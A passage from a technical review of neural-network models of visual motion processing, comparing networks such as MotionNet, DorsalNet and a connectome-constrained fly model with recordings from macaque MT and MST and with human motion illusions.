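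Rideaux and Welchman trace the tendency to judge faint patterns as slower to a property of photographs. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so the view through a window moving slowly across one changes little, and slow films have less contrast over space and time. The correlation between speed and contrast was only 0.19 across 5,000 films, but when the experimenters altered the films to reverse it, a network trained on the altered films estimated faint patterns as faster. Networks trained on twice as many slow films as fast ones, or twice as many fast as slow, still estimated faint patterns as slower.

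Rideaux and Welchman then tested eight people with gratings that were either fainter or fluctuated in speed from frame to frame around an unchanged average. Both changes made people less certain of the speed, and the fluctuation did so more. If people generally assumed that things move slowly, the fluctuating grating should therefore have looked even slower than the faint one. The faint grating did look slower, but the fluctuating one showed no reliable shift, and the two conditions differed significantly. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the stimulus itself varies and people measure its speed well at each moment, so the assumption need not come into play. Rideaux and Welchman do not reject Bayesian models altogether, but they think earlier ones were wrong about the source of prior knowledge.

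### An MT layer left free

Each of MotionNet's MT units was assigned one direction and speed, and nearly all of them were pattern cells, unlike the neurons in monkey MT. Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, removed this fixed assignment. Their second network has a layer of 64 units between the filters and the output, which consists of two numbers, horizontal and vertical velocity. This middle layer developed a mixture of component and pattern units, like that in MT. The component units were more sharply tuned to single gratings, which may be why they remained after training.

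Some of the middle units also became tuned to speed, preferring a fixed ratio of temporal to spatial frequency, while the V1 units did not. Slow-tuned units drew mainly on V1 units that prefer fine stripes and slow flicker. Physiologists had proposed this wiring pattern but could not trace it in a living brain. Pattern units in the network tended to be speed-tuned (r = 0.72), but the macaque study that looked for this relation did not find it. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the recorded neurons covered too narrow a range of speed tuning to reveal it.

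The network also reproduces reverse-phi, an illusion in which dots that switch from white to black as they jump to the right appear to move left. Neurons in macaque V1 and MT reverse their preferred directions in response to these dots. The network's units do too, because a pattern that flips its contrast while moving right correlates better with filters for leftward motion.

Nobody had explained the speed of reverse-phi motion. The network overestimated the speed of small reverse-phi jumps and underestimated that of large ones. Its estimate depends on the relative difference in activity between the units for the two opposite directions. As the jump grows, both become more active at about the same rate, so this difference shrinks. Some preliminary observations suggest that people make the same errors, but nobody has tested this properly.

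All of this evidence comes from comparing the networks with biological vision on tuning and illusions. Neither study fitted a readout to recorded responses, so they do not show how much of an MT neuron's response to a natural film such a network would predict.

### Accurate networks and human mistakes

Engineers train networks to estimate the velocity of every pixel in a film, a task called optical flow estimation. RAFT, a well-known example from 2020, works on two successive frames. It computes a list of features for each pixel, tabulates how similar every pixel in the first frame is to every pixel in the second, and uses the table to refine its estimate in steps. Adelson and Bergen argued that the visual system can often do without this kind of matching. Such networks now estimate the true motion in natural scenes more accurately than people do, but their estimates are often unstable for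 the plain gratings and shapes used in vision experiments.

Shin'ya Nishida's group at Kyoto University wanted a network that estimates motion in natural films and also errs as people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling Human Visual Motion Processing with Trainable Motion Energy Sensing*, describe a model with two stages. The first has 256 motion energy units like those of the hand-built models, except that training sets each unit's preferred direction, speed and shape. The second stage combines their outputs across the image. It compares the patterns of motion energy φ at every two locations i and j:

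A_ij = φᵢ·φⱼ / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖).

Each location then takes in motion signals from all the others, weighted by exp(sA_ij), where s is a learned constant. Locations with similar motion become strongly linked even when they are far apart. This is a form of attention, the core operation in transformers. The model repeats the step several times, much as signals might settle in MT. The group trained it on the true velocities in the animated film Sintel, on other videos, and on simple gratings and shapes.

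Like people, the model reverses the direction of the fluted square wave, but the matching networks do not. The model also pools motion selectively. When many small gratings drift in different directions that are all consistent with one downward movement, people see the whole field move down. If small plaids replace the gratings, each patch has an unambiguous direction and people stop pooling. The model also stops pooling, and its long-distance links weaken.

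To compare models with people in natural scenes, the group used an earlier experiment in which people had reported the velocity they saw at points in Sintel. People are mostly right, so any accurate model will agree with them. The useful quantity is the agreement that remains once the true motion is held constant:

ρ = (r_hm − r_ht r_mt) / √((1 − r_ht²)(1 − r_mt²)),

where h stands for the human reports, m for the model and t for the truth. The published figures imply that people's reports correlated with the truth at about 0.92.

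| Model | Average error against true motion | Correlation with people | Correlation with people, true motion held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| FlowNet 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| FlowFormer | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| RAFT, retrained on the group's films | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Two-stage model, first stage only | 1.49 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Two-stage model, complete | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

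The two-stage model is four times less accurate than RAFT, but its errors go in the same direction as people's more often. Retraining RAFT closed more than half of the gap between them, so much of the two-stage model's advantage comes from the training films rather than the design. The two-stage model is also not more human by every measure, since RAFT's estimates were still slightly closer on average to the velocities that people reported (a distance of 0.93, against 0.98 for the two-stage model). The self-motion network of Mineault and colleagues, given a linear readout of velocity, correlated with people at only 0.20, so a network can model dorsal neurons well without containing a usable map of velocities.

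### Second-order motion

First-order motion is the movement of something lighter or darker than its surroundings. Second-order motion is the movement of something that differs from its surroundings only in another property, such as texture or contrast. Mather and Murdoch (2023), in *Order-specific and non-specific motion responses in the human visual system*, used blocks on a uniform grey background. First-order blocks were a plain lighter or darker grey, and second-order blocks contained a fine random texture with the same average brightness as the background. People can tell which way either kind jumps. They did worse when the blocks changed from one kind to the other between frames, getting at best 65 to 75% correct, but this was still better than chance, so some part of the visual system must respond to both kinds.

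Motion energy units largely miss second-order motion because the light and dark specks in the texture cancel out. If the pixels are +1 and −1, they average to zero, the same as the grey background. Squaring each pixel first turns the texture into a patch of ones on a background of zeros, which a motion energy unit can track. Vision scientists call this scheme filter-rectify-filter.

*Machine Learning Modeling for Multi-order Human Visual Motion Processing* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second pathway based on this principle to the model. The pathway has five layers of small space-time filters, each with a nonlinearity, and their output goes to further motion energy units. Even with this pathway, the model could not detect second-order motion after training on ordinary films. Training on artificial second-order patterns would presumably have worked, but animals rarely meet such patterns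 in a pure form, so it is puzzling that they can see them at all.

The group hypothesized that the ability helps with shiny and transparent objects. Reflections slide across a moving metal bowl in ways that have little to do with the bowl's own motion. The researchers rendered two sets of films with the same kinds of scene and movement, one with only matte objects and the other with glossy, metallic and transparent ones. In both sets, the correct answer was the motion of the object, regardless of how the reflections moved.

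One test used still photographs over which an invisible region moved, blurring, rippling or scrambling the image beneath it. It included seven kinds of disturbance, with 40 scenes of each. People used a mouse to match the region's speed and direction, and their answers correlated with the true motion at 0.983. RAFT's correlation was 0.102. The two-pathway model trained on glossy objects correlated with the human answers at 0.902. Only three people took part, two of them authors, but with agreement this close, a larger group would probably not change the conclusion.

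Glossy training also improved most of the engineering networks, but their estimates remained poorer and more erratic than those of the two-pathway model. In that model, units in the original pathway responded mainly to first-order gratings, while units in the new pathway responded more to second-order gratings. Glossy training sharpened this division. The result shows that animals could have learned to see second-order motion from shiny objects. They might have learned it equally well from moving shadows or rippling water, but the experiment compared only matte with non-matte materials.

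### Motion seen in still pictures

Unlike the illusions discussed so far, Rotating Snakes is a static image. Its rings of repeated coloured or grey elements, arranged in an uneven sequence of brightness, seem to turn when the viewer blinks or makes a small eye movement. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten motion models on this illusion, including RAFT, the self-motion network and both of the Kyoto models. One of the researchers, Zitang Sun, helped build the Kyoto models.

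They used grey, blue-yellow and red-green versions, all of which most people see turning counterclockwise. Control pictures contained the same elements in an order that abolishes the illusion. Each model received a short film in one of four forms:

- the picture unchanged throughout;
- a blank white field followed by the picture, to imitate its sudden appearance;
- the picture jumping by a small distance, as it does on the retina during the tiny eye movements called microsaccades;
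- the picture jumping further, as in ordinary eye movements.

The score compares the model's velocities P with those of a rotating disc R, over all locations:

ρ = Σ Pᵢ·Rᵢ / (‖P‖ ‖R‖).

It is 1 for counterclockwise rotation and −1 for clockwise.

Nine of the ten models correctly estimated the velocities of a disc that really turned, but no model produced smooth rotation from the illusion. The engineering networks estimated almost no motion for the unchanged picture, and after a jump their estimates mostly matched the jump. Only the two-pathway model produced partly counterclockwise motion for the grey and blue-yellow versions, mainly after small jumps. Its scores for the matching controls were near zero, so the jump itself did not cause this motion. For the red-green version, it often produced rotation in the wrong direction.

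The score penalizes models that register the jump correctly. A uniform shift adds nothing to the sum in the numerator, because its contributions from opposite sides of the disc cancel, but it increases ‖P‖ in the denominator. A weak rotation mixed with a strong shift therefore scores close to zero.

RAFT and the first Kyoto model still did not match the two-pathway model after being retrained on its films, which suggests that its design explains the difference. Removing either pathway substantially weakened the effect, as did leaving both the glossy objects and the untextured shapes out of the training films. Most earlier explanations of the illusion rely on first-order motion alone and hold that differences in contrast change how quickly neurons respond, which produces a false motion signal. Rosario and colleagues think these explanations may be incomplete. But the first Kyoto model could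 not have produced such delays, because the time course of its energy filters does not depend on contrast, so its failure is weak evidence against them.

Results on other still pictures were mixed. In the Ouchi illusion, a central disc seems to slide against its surround. Both Kyoto models separated the two regions, which fits the view that first-order motion is enough to produce the illusion. No model captured the slow rotation that people see in central drift illusions. The models also lack anything like peripheral vision, which is where people mostly see the Snakes turn.

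### A fly's motion circuit

In the fruit fly, researchers know much of the wiring as well as the task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses, reconstructed from electron microscope images. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. In outline, the voltage V of neuron i follows

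τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + bᵢ + Σⱼ s α nᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ).

The number of synapses nᵢⱼ comes from the connectome, and the sign s (excitatory or inhibitory) comes from data on the neurons' transmitters and receptors. Training sets only the time constant τ and resting level b of each cell type and the strength α of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. This leaves 734 free parameters, compared with the more than a million that a network without the wiring data would have.

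The group trained the model to estimate optical flow in Sintel. A small additional network converted the neurons' activity at each instant into velocities. This network had no access to earlier activity, so the simulated neurons had to compare different moments themselves. The training used no neural recordings. The group trained 50 copies from different starting points and examined the ten that performed best on the task.

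These ten models were compared with results from 26 experimental studies. Some fly neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Taken together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which it is known. They also predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark edges, each in four subtypes for the four main directions, and that the cells feeding them have no preferred direction. This is a closer match than any reported for MT, since each simulated neuron represents an identified real one and can be compared with it without a fitted readout.

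By removing parts of the model's information, Lappalainen and colleagues could see what the wiring and the task each contributed:

- With the full wiring but random values for the free numbers, the model still got the preferences for bright or dark right. It predicted direction selectivity poorly, so that depended on the training.
- With training but only a list of which cell types connect to which, it predicted the neurons poorly.
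- Knowing which individual cells connect was enough for T4 and T5 to become direction-selective. To get the *right* preferred directions, the model also needed the synapse counts.

Combining the wiring with training did not always produce the right direction preferences either. Of the 50 copies, one group had T4c neurons that correctly preferred upward motion, another had T4c neurons that preferred downward motion, and a third had T4c neurons with no preference. The upward group did the task best, but its average error was less than half a per cent lower than the downward group's. In the downward group, two of the cell types that provide input to T4 had also swapped their preferences for bright and dark, so recording from either type would have been enough to rule the group out.

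Sparse wiring seems to be part of why the method works. In a separate simulation, the group trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its task and a map showing which units were connected, but not how strongly. The recovered activity correlated with the original at 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, and at 0.38 when four-fifths did. When the group added estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

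No such map exists for MT, and in 2024 researchers were still only discussing a connectome for the whole mouse brain. Models of MT must therefore rely much more on the choice of task, which the fly study did not test. It compared trained values with random ones, and training on another task that requires motion detection might have produced much the same values as training on optical flow.

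## Networks trained to estimate self-motion, tested on MT and MST

Estimating the velocity of each patch of the image is only one possible task for MT. When an animal walks or turns its head, the whole image on its retina moves, and the animal can use that movement to work out where it is going. In 2021 Mineault and colleagues proposed that the need to estimate self-motion could by itself explain how neurons in the dorsal stream respond. They trained a network called DorsalNet to estimate a camera's movement from video, then compared its units with recordings from V1, MT and MST. Two years later *Truly pattern*, a study of rat visual cortex, still ranked DorsalNet as the best computer model of the dorsal stream. On a much larger set of recordings, it has since performed slightly worse than a network trained to recognise actions, and both performed worse than a network fitted to the neurons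 themselves.

### A simulated walk

The group made its films in Microsoft AirSim, a drone simulator, but chose settings that imitate a person on foot. The camera travels 1.4 to 2 metres above the ground at up to 3 metres per second. Its direction of travel is usually within about 40 degrees of straight ahead horizontally and 15 degrees vertically. It turns as it moves, typically at up to 30 degrees per second sideways and 10 up or down. The training set contained 39,645 films of 112 by 112 pixels, each with ten frames spanning a third of a second.

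The network had to estimate five numbers from each film: the horizontal and vertical angles of the heading, the speed, and the rates at which the camera turned sideways and up or down. The simulator supplied the correct values. An animal could get similar information from the balance organs of its inner ear and from its own commands to its muscles, so it would not need a teacher to learn this task.

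DorsalNet is small. Its first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels and five frames. After a pooling layer come four residual blocks, in which the input skips past the filters and rejoins their output:

y = x + F(x).

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its filters compute, so each block needs to learn only a correction to x. This makes deep networks easier to train. In DorsalNet, two of the four blocks contain filters that combine three successive frames, while the other two process each frame separately. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last block is layer 5.

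### The scores in 2021

The group tested DorsalNet on two sets of recordings from V1, two from MT and one from MST. Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023) also used one of the MT sets and describe it in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*. It covers 84 neurons, recorded while monkeys watched moving dots whose overall pattern of motion changed smoothly. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on held-out data, divided by the noise ceiling where the experimenters had repeated a stimulus.

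The comparison models included MotionNet, the image-velocity network of Rideaux and Welchman. Mineault's group fitted readouts from both networks with ridge regression, which can spread small weights over every feature, and with boosting. Boosting starts with no features, repeatedly adds a little of whichever one best reduces the remaining error, and stops after at most 100 steps, so a boosted readout depends on relatively few features.

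| Network and readout | V1, first set | V1, second set | MT, dots | MT, second set | MST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionNet, boosting | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| DorsalNet, boosting | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| MotionNet, ridge regression | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| DorsalNet, ridge regression | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

DorsalNet clearly led on both MT sets and on MST with boosting, but most of that lead disappeared with ridge regression. Enlarging the films by half raised MotionNet's scores to 0.252 on the MT dots and 0.452 on MST, compared with 0.251 and 0.454 for DorsalNet at the original size. The standard errors were about 0.02 and 0.05, so the networks were indistinguishable on those two sets. DorsalNet kept a small advantage on the second MT set.

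How strong the case for self-motion looks therefore depends on the readout. Boosting favors a network whose individual features already resemble neurons, whereas ridge regression can combine features that do not into a good prediction. Plausibly, MotionNet contains most of the necessary information, and DorsalNet has it in a more neuron-like form. If so, the gap between estimating image velocity and estimating self-motion is smaller than the boosted scores suggest.

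*Truly pattern* tested DorsalNet's units independently with gratings and plaids drifting in 12 directions. The share of component units fell sharply from layer 0 to layer 5, while the share of pattern units rose steadily. Physiologists see a similar change between V1 and MT.

The rat researchers then used DorsalNet's units to predict 58 component cells and 17 pattern cells from rat visual cortex. A readout restricted to the network's pattern units reproduced plaid tuning well enough for almost 70% of the pattern cells to keep their classification, compared with fewer than 30% for a readout restricted to component units. For component cells, the component units succeeded in about 60% of cases, while the pattern units failed almost completely. This result is partly expected, because units chosen for pattern tuning ought to fit pattern cells. But it does show that the network's two kinds of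 unit function differently, and that a readout cannot easily turn one kind into the other.

### What the films contributed

The 2021 study reported that networks trained on videos of human actions, with or without labels, could not explain dorsal responses. Differences in the videos, the task or both could explain this. Contrastive predictive coding, one of the rival methods, helps to separate these explanations because it can learn from any video. The network summarises the opening of a video and must then pick out the summary of what comes next from a set of decoys. It uses no labels, including labels for the camera's movement.

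The group trained this method on UCF, a collection of action clips, and separately on the simulated walks. The first-layer filters were selective for orientation but not direction of motion after training on the action clips, and selective for both after training on the walks. The first-layer filters of I3D, a network trained to name actions, were also not selective for direction.

On the MT dots data, the contrastive network trained on the walks scored 0.250 and DorsalNet scored 0.251, according to figures Vafaii and colleagues quote from the 2021 study. Training on self-motion labels gave DorsalNet no measurable advantage on those neurons.

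The walks may have taught direction because the camera in them is always moving. Almost every part of the image therefore moves, and a network can hardly predict the next frame without registering the direction of that motion. In an action clip, the camera may stay nearly still while a person swims or plays the violin, and the pool or the violin reveals the action in any single frame. A network can then do well without using most of the motion.

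The two networks tied on 84 neurons and one kind of stimulus, so the labels may still be useful for MST, whose neurons respond to larger patterns of motion. But the tie weakens the case for inferring MT's purpose from DorsalNet's success, for the same reason that contrastive networks weakened the case for inferring IT's purpose from the success of object-naming networks.

### Head turns predict the fit better than heading does

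As a further argument for the task, Mineault's group measured how well self-motion could be estimated from each layer of each network, and correlated the error with how well that layer predicted neural responses. A negative correlation means that layers with smaller errors predicted the responses better.

| Quantity estimated | V1 | MT | MST |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.39 | −0.66 | −0.53 |
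| Heading, left or right | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Heading, up or down | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speed | −0.12 | −0.40 | −0.13 |
| Turning, left or right | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.69 |
| Turning, up or down | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

The top row supports the hypothesis, and the relation is stronger in MT and MST than in V1, as expected if the dorsal stream specialises in self-motion. The remaining rows, however, show that the overall relation comes mainly from skill at estimating how fast the camera turns. Skill at estimating heading, the quantity most often associated with MST, had practically no relation to the neural fit in any area.

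Simple geometry suggests a reason. Take a point at horizontal image position x, where x is the tangent of its angle from straight ahead, and at a distance Z in depth. If the observer moves forward at speed T while turning right at a rate Ω, the point moves across the image at

u = xT/Z − Ω(1 + x²).

The first term comes from walking and the second from turning, and only the first depends on how far away the point is. At 1.5 metres per second, the average speed in the training films, walking contributes 0.36 × 1.5 / 5, or about 0.11, for a point 5 metres away and 20 degrees to the right. A turn of 30 degrees (0.52 radians) per second contributes about 0.59 in the opposite direction. The turn therefore moves that part of the image more than five times as fast as walking, and it moves the rest of the image at a similar velocity.

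A network can therefore estimate the rate of turning largely by measuring the average velocity of the image. A network trained to measure velocity would develop the same skill without learning about self-motion. The correlations fit the idea that MT measures image velocity about as well as the idea that it helps estimate self-motion.

An average over the whole image still gives much less information than a map of velocities. DorsalNet has no output for local motion, so Rosario and colleagues had to train a linear decoder on features from several of its layers to estimate it for their tests with illusions.

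The correlations are hard to interpret for two reasons. Few of the networks may have estimated heading well, in which case their performance varied too little to show a clear relationship with the neural scores. The data points are also not independent, since they include several layers from each network. In DorsalNet, layers 2, 3 and 4 respond so similarly to the training films that every pair of them scores above 0.9 on a standard similarity index that runs from 0 to 1.

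### STSBench

Each set of recordings available in 2021 covered dozens of neurons, too few to distinguish rival models reliably. *STSBENCH*, which Trepka and colleagues first presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, raised the number of neurons to 2,244. They recorded from two male macaques over eight sessions, using long Neuropixels probes.

Each monkey kept its eyes on a small spot while full-screen video clips played behind the spot. The 4,533 clips came from Ego4D, a collection of videos that people recorded with cameras worn on the head or body during everyday activities. Each clip lasted 200 milliseconds, or five frames, and six to nine clips played in a row without a pause. Trepka and colleagues set aside 40 clips for testing and showed them repeatedly. They used the rest for fitting and showed about 2,200 of these in an average session. They measured a neuron's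 response to each clip as its firing rate between 40 and 240 milliseconds after the clip began.

To check that this number carries information about motion, they computed the average direction of motion in every clip with a standard algorithm, then trained a linear decoder to recover it from the neurons. On the test clips, the cosine of the angle between the decoded and true directions averaged 0.92, or an error of roughly 23 degrees. Shuffling the directions between clips reduced the average to 0.05. About 100 neurons were enough to reach most of the decoder's accuracy, and the most informative ones had the bell-shaped direction tuning that physiologists find with gratings.

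Trepka and colleagues cropped the 640 by 360 pixel frame to a 150 by 150 square to cover most of the neurons' receptive fields, then resized the square for the models. For each pretrained network, they fitted readouts to four layers at two input sizes. The scores are R², the share of variance in the test responses that the models explained, averaged over neurons, with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.005.

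| Model | Layer with the best score | Input size (pixels) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, first frame only | 1 and 2 (tied) | 112 | 0.185 |
| Hand-built Gabor filters | simple cells | 224 | 0.266 |
| Self-motion network (DorsalNet) | 2 | 112 | 0.289 |
| Action-recognition network | 2 | 224 | 0.303 |
| Five-layer network fitted end to end | 5 | 64 | 0.338 |

### Reading the ImageNet score

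The ImageNet network did worst, well behind hand-designed filters, although in the ventral stream ImageNet networks did better than such filters. But the experimenters gave the network only the first of the five frames, so it had no information about motion. Its score measures how much of the response of MT and MST neurons can be predicted from a still picture. Running the network on every frame might raise the score somewhat.

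Seen that way, 0.185 is surprisingly high, more than half the best model's score. MT neurons respond to contrast as well as motion, and a neuron will fire more when its receptive field contains a strong edge than a blank wall. A still frame may also contain clues about how things are about to move. In footage from a body-worn camera, for instance, the ground tends to stream downwards as the wearer walks. Either way, a good part of the variance that these clips evoke has little to do with measuring velocity, and a model can explain it without modelling motion.

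Trepka and colleagues do not appear to have corrected these scores for noise, but their reliability cut-off limits how large the correction could be. They kept only neurons whose average responses in separate subsets of the repeats correlated above 0.5. If the subsets were halves, the Spearman–Brown formula gives every neuron's full average a reliability of at least 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Correction would then raise the best model's score from 0.338 to at most 0.338 / 0.67, or 0.51, so that model would explain between a third and a half of the explainable variance. The other scores would rise in roughly the same proportion, so their order would not change much.

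### Action recognition and self-motion change places

The action networks in the 2021 study included r3d_18, which was trained on Kinetics, a collection of action videos. According to the study's project page, r3d_18 "does not learn motion-like representations". Trepka and colleagues found that an 18-layer network of the same kind, also trained on Kinetics, scored higher than DorsalNet.

The margin was 0.014, more than twice its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent, so chance differences between neurons probably do not explain it. However, all the neurons were tested on the same 40 clips, and a different 40 might shift the two scores by different amounts. The result therefore supports the conclusion that self-motion training no longer has a clear advantage more strongly than the conclusion that action training is better.

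The layers give a fuller picture than the best scores. Taking the better of the two input sizes each time:

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first frame only | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.090 |
| Action recognition | 0.301 | 0.303 | 0.234 | 0.147 |
| Self-motion | 0.260 | 0.289 | 0.275 | 0.250 |

The action network predicts the neurons best from its early layers and much worse towards its output. Trepka and colleagues take this to mean that MT and MST neurons respond to simpler properties of the image than those that distinguish one action from another. The early layers may contain general-purpose filters for moving edges, of a kind that a network would learn from many tasks on natural video. DorsalNet predicts the neurons about equally well from every layer, and it does better than the action network in the two later layers. The same layer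 number does not mark the same depth in both networks, so comparing them layer by layer is only a rough guide. Still, a researcher who chose a late layer in advance as the model of MT would have found that DorsalNet predicted the neurons better.

If the action network resembles MT only in its early layers, before it has begun to separate actions, its high score does not suggest that MT exists to recognise actions. DorsalNet's scores stay high closer to the output, where the task should have the greatest effect. This is some evidence for the self-motion hypothesis, although the velocity explanation would account for it equally well.

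It also helps reconcile the high score with the lack of direction selectivity in action networks' filters. A network can become direction-selective even if its first-layer filters don't prefer a direction, because a later unit can combine two filters that differ in both position and timing, as Adelson and Bergen described. First-layer filters are the easiest to display, but they are therefore an unreliable guide to what the next few layers can do.

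### Possible reasons for the reversal

The two studies used different stimuli. Moving dots, like those in the first MT set, carry little information besides motion. Ego4D clips also contain surfaces, shadows, hands and colour, and a network trained on real footage has learned features for these. DorsalNet was trained only on computer-generated scenes, so it should do relatively well on dots and worse on natural clips. But Ego4D's cameras move with the people who wear them, which should suit a network trained on a moving camera. Showing the same neurons both dots and clips, and scoring both networks on each, would test this explanation.

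The clips were also short, lasting about two thirds as long as DorsalNet's training films and having half as many frames. Because each clip abruptly replaced the last, the measured firing includes the burst that follows any sudden change of picture. That burst probably depends on contrast and content at least as much as on motion. Using longer clips and leaving out the first part of the response would give motion more weight.

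The crop of 150 by 150 pixels, about a tenth of the frame, also limits the test. An observer's movement shows most clearly in the pattern of motion across a wide view, so a network that is given only a small part of the view has little chance to use what it learned about such patterns. The crop is reasonable for MT neurons with small receptive fields but less so for MST neurons, which respond to motion over large areas. Trepka and colleagues scored the two areas together, and a few of their neurons may have come from a neighbouring parietal area, 7a. The comparison therefore cannot show whether self-motion training does better in MST, where one would most expect it to, than in MT.

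DorsalNet scored 0.289 when the crop was resized to 112 pixels wide, the size of its training films, and 0.259 at 224 pixels, while the action network's best score barely changed. Enlarging a film also makes everything in it move faster in pixels per frame, and a network is likely to perform best at the speeds it was trained on.

The amount of data could matter too. The action network is far larger than DorsalNet, whose blocks each output only 32 feature channels. With a few dozen neurons and limited footage, a readout may be unable to find the useful features in a large network, so a small network whose features are already suitable has the advantage. With about 2,200 clips per session, a readout can use more of the larger network's varied features. If that is the explanation, the ranking should reverse again when experimenters refit the readouts on a small part of the existing data.

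### A network fitted to the neurons beats every task

Trepka and colleagues trained all the weights of the best model in the comparison to predict the recorded responses, rather than to perform a task. The model has five layers of 32 channels, and it explained about 12% more variance than the action network and 17% more than DorsalNet. Scores improved with depth up to five layers but not beyond. A version with one layer scored 0.206, below the hand-built Gabor filters, and one with three layers scored 0.276.

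The size of the data set made this possible. The filters of the five-layer network contain about 170,000 weights, which all the neurons share, so every response helps to set them. The 2,244 neurons, with an average of 2,215 clips each, gave roughly five million responses, or about 30 per weight. This exceeds the rule of thumb of ten training examples per weight, which the early recordings from V4 and IT could not meet. The effective ratio is lower, because different neurons' responses to the same clip are related and each neuron also needs its own readout weights.

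The fitted network may have outperformed the others partly by exploiting regularities specific to Ego4D. It was trained on Ego4D clips and tested on other clips from the same collection, while the other networks learned their filters from quite different videos. Testing all the models on dots, gratings and plaids would show whether the fitted network has learned how MT responds to motion in general or only how it responds to Ego4D clips.

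Even so, the result sets a useful standard. It shows that a small network can compute more of what these neurons do than networks trained on either task have, so neither self-motion nor action recognition, as researchers have posed them so far, fully accounts for the two areas. A new task would have to close that gap, but the fitted network does not reveal what that task is. The fitted network also predicted neurons with broad electrical spikes, which are probably excitatory, better than those with narrow spikes, which are probably inhibitory. This fits evidence that inhibitory neurons are less selective.

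### Outlines, and eyes that hold still

A model can also fail to match how people use motion. In the conference presentation *Do CNNs Trained on Self-Motion Videos Develop Sensitivity to 1st- and 3rd-order*, Zhu, Serre and Warren (2024) tested DorsalNet on displays from experiments in which people followed a virtual crowd. The researchers could move the texture on each object's surface in the same direction as its outline or in the opposite direction. Motion energy units respond to the texture. Following the outline requires tracking a feature as it changes position, which vision scientists call third-order motion. People's walking direction depends mostly on the outlines and only weakly on the texture.

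DorsalNet resembled people in two of the three displays. In the control display, both responded more strongly as more objects moved, and neither showed a difference between the two directions of texture. When the texture shifted by steps that gave coherent motion, both responded more if it moved with the outlines, but this effect vanished when the steps were too small or too large. Blurring the outlines in the third display made people depend more on the texture, so the difference between the two directions grew, but it did not grow in DorsalNet. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network has a mechanism for motion energy but none for tracking features. Motion energy was apparently enough to learn the training task, so the task would not have required the network to follow outlines.

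DorsalNet's training films also differ from natural vision in that the camera points wherever the simulated head points. A person who is walking usually looks at something and holds it steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head. The point being looked at stays nearly still on the retina, and the motion elsewhere on the retina depends on where that point lies. The head also bobs and sways with each step, so its direction of travel keeps changing.

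Powell, Oh and Hayhoe (2025), in *A deep learning model of self-motion using gaze-centered image sequences*, recorded someone walking through virtual environments with different arrangements of depth and centred each frame on the point of gaze. They trained a network of similar design on these films to estimate how the head moved and turned. The network learned the task well, even though the films contained saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes from one point to the next. It also developed tuning for speed and direction like that in MT and MST. Training on self-motion can therefore produce MT-like tuning without the unnaturally steady camera of the earlier films.

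Powell and colleagues report tuning but no score against recorded neurons. Trepka's recordings are the obvious data for computing one, but they are not ideal. The monkeys looked at a fixed spot while footage from a camera worn by someone else moved behind it, so the scene slid across the centre of their vision whenever the wearer turned. Walking animals seldom experience this, because their eyes compensate. A fair test of gaze-centred training would need recordings from monkeys watching films stabilised on a point in the scene, or from monkeys that are free to move their eyes.

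## Estimating self-motion or reconstructing optic flow

DorsalNet had to learn to measure motion from pixels and then work out the camera's movement from that motion. Several studies of MSTd skip the first step by giving a network the flow field itself, a grid of arrows showing the speed and direction of motion in each part of the image. They then test which training goal makes the network's units respond like MSTd neurons. So far, models that only learn to reproduce their input have mostly resembled MSTd more than networks that learn to estimate self-motion accurately.

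### What a flow field contains

Longuet-Higgins and Prazdny published the general equation for optic flow in 1980. For an image plane at distance 1 from the eye (a focal length of 1), the point at horizontal position x and vertical position y moves at

ẋ = (xT_z − T_x)/Z + xyR_x − (1 + x²)R_y + yR_z,
ẏ = (yT_z − T_y)/Z + (1 + y²)R_x − xyR_y − xR_z.

T_x, T_y and T_z are the observer's sideways, vertical and forward speeds. R_x, R_y and R_z are the rates of pitch (nodding), yaw (turning left or right) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder). Z is the depth of whatever appears at that point and affects only the translation terms.

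If an observer walks straight ahead at 1 metre per second towards a surface 4 metres away, the image at x = 0.5 and y = 0 moves right at 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. If the observer instead stands still and turns left at 0.1 radians per second, a yaw of −0.1, the same point moves right at 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.125. An observer could not tell the two movements apart from that point alone, but could by adding the point at x = −0.5, where walking gives −0.125 and turning still gives 0.125.

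The observer can recover both movements from the two points. If the surface is equally far away at both points, adding the two velocities cancels the forward motion and leaves −2.5R_y, while subtracting them cancels the turn and leaves T_z/Z. The observer cannot tell the speed from this ratio alone, because walking at 2 metres per second towards a surface 8 metres away would give the same value.

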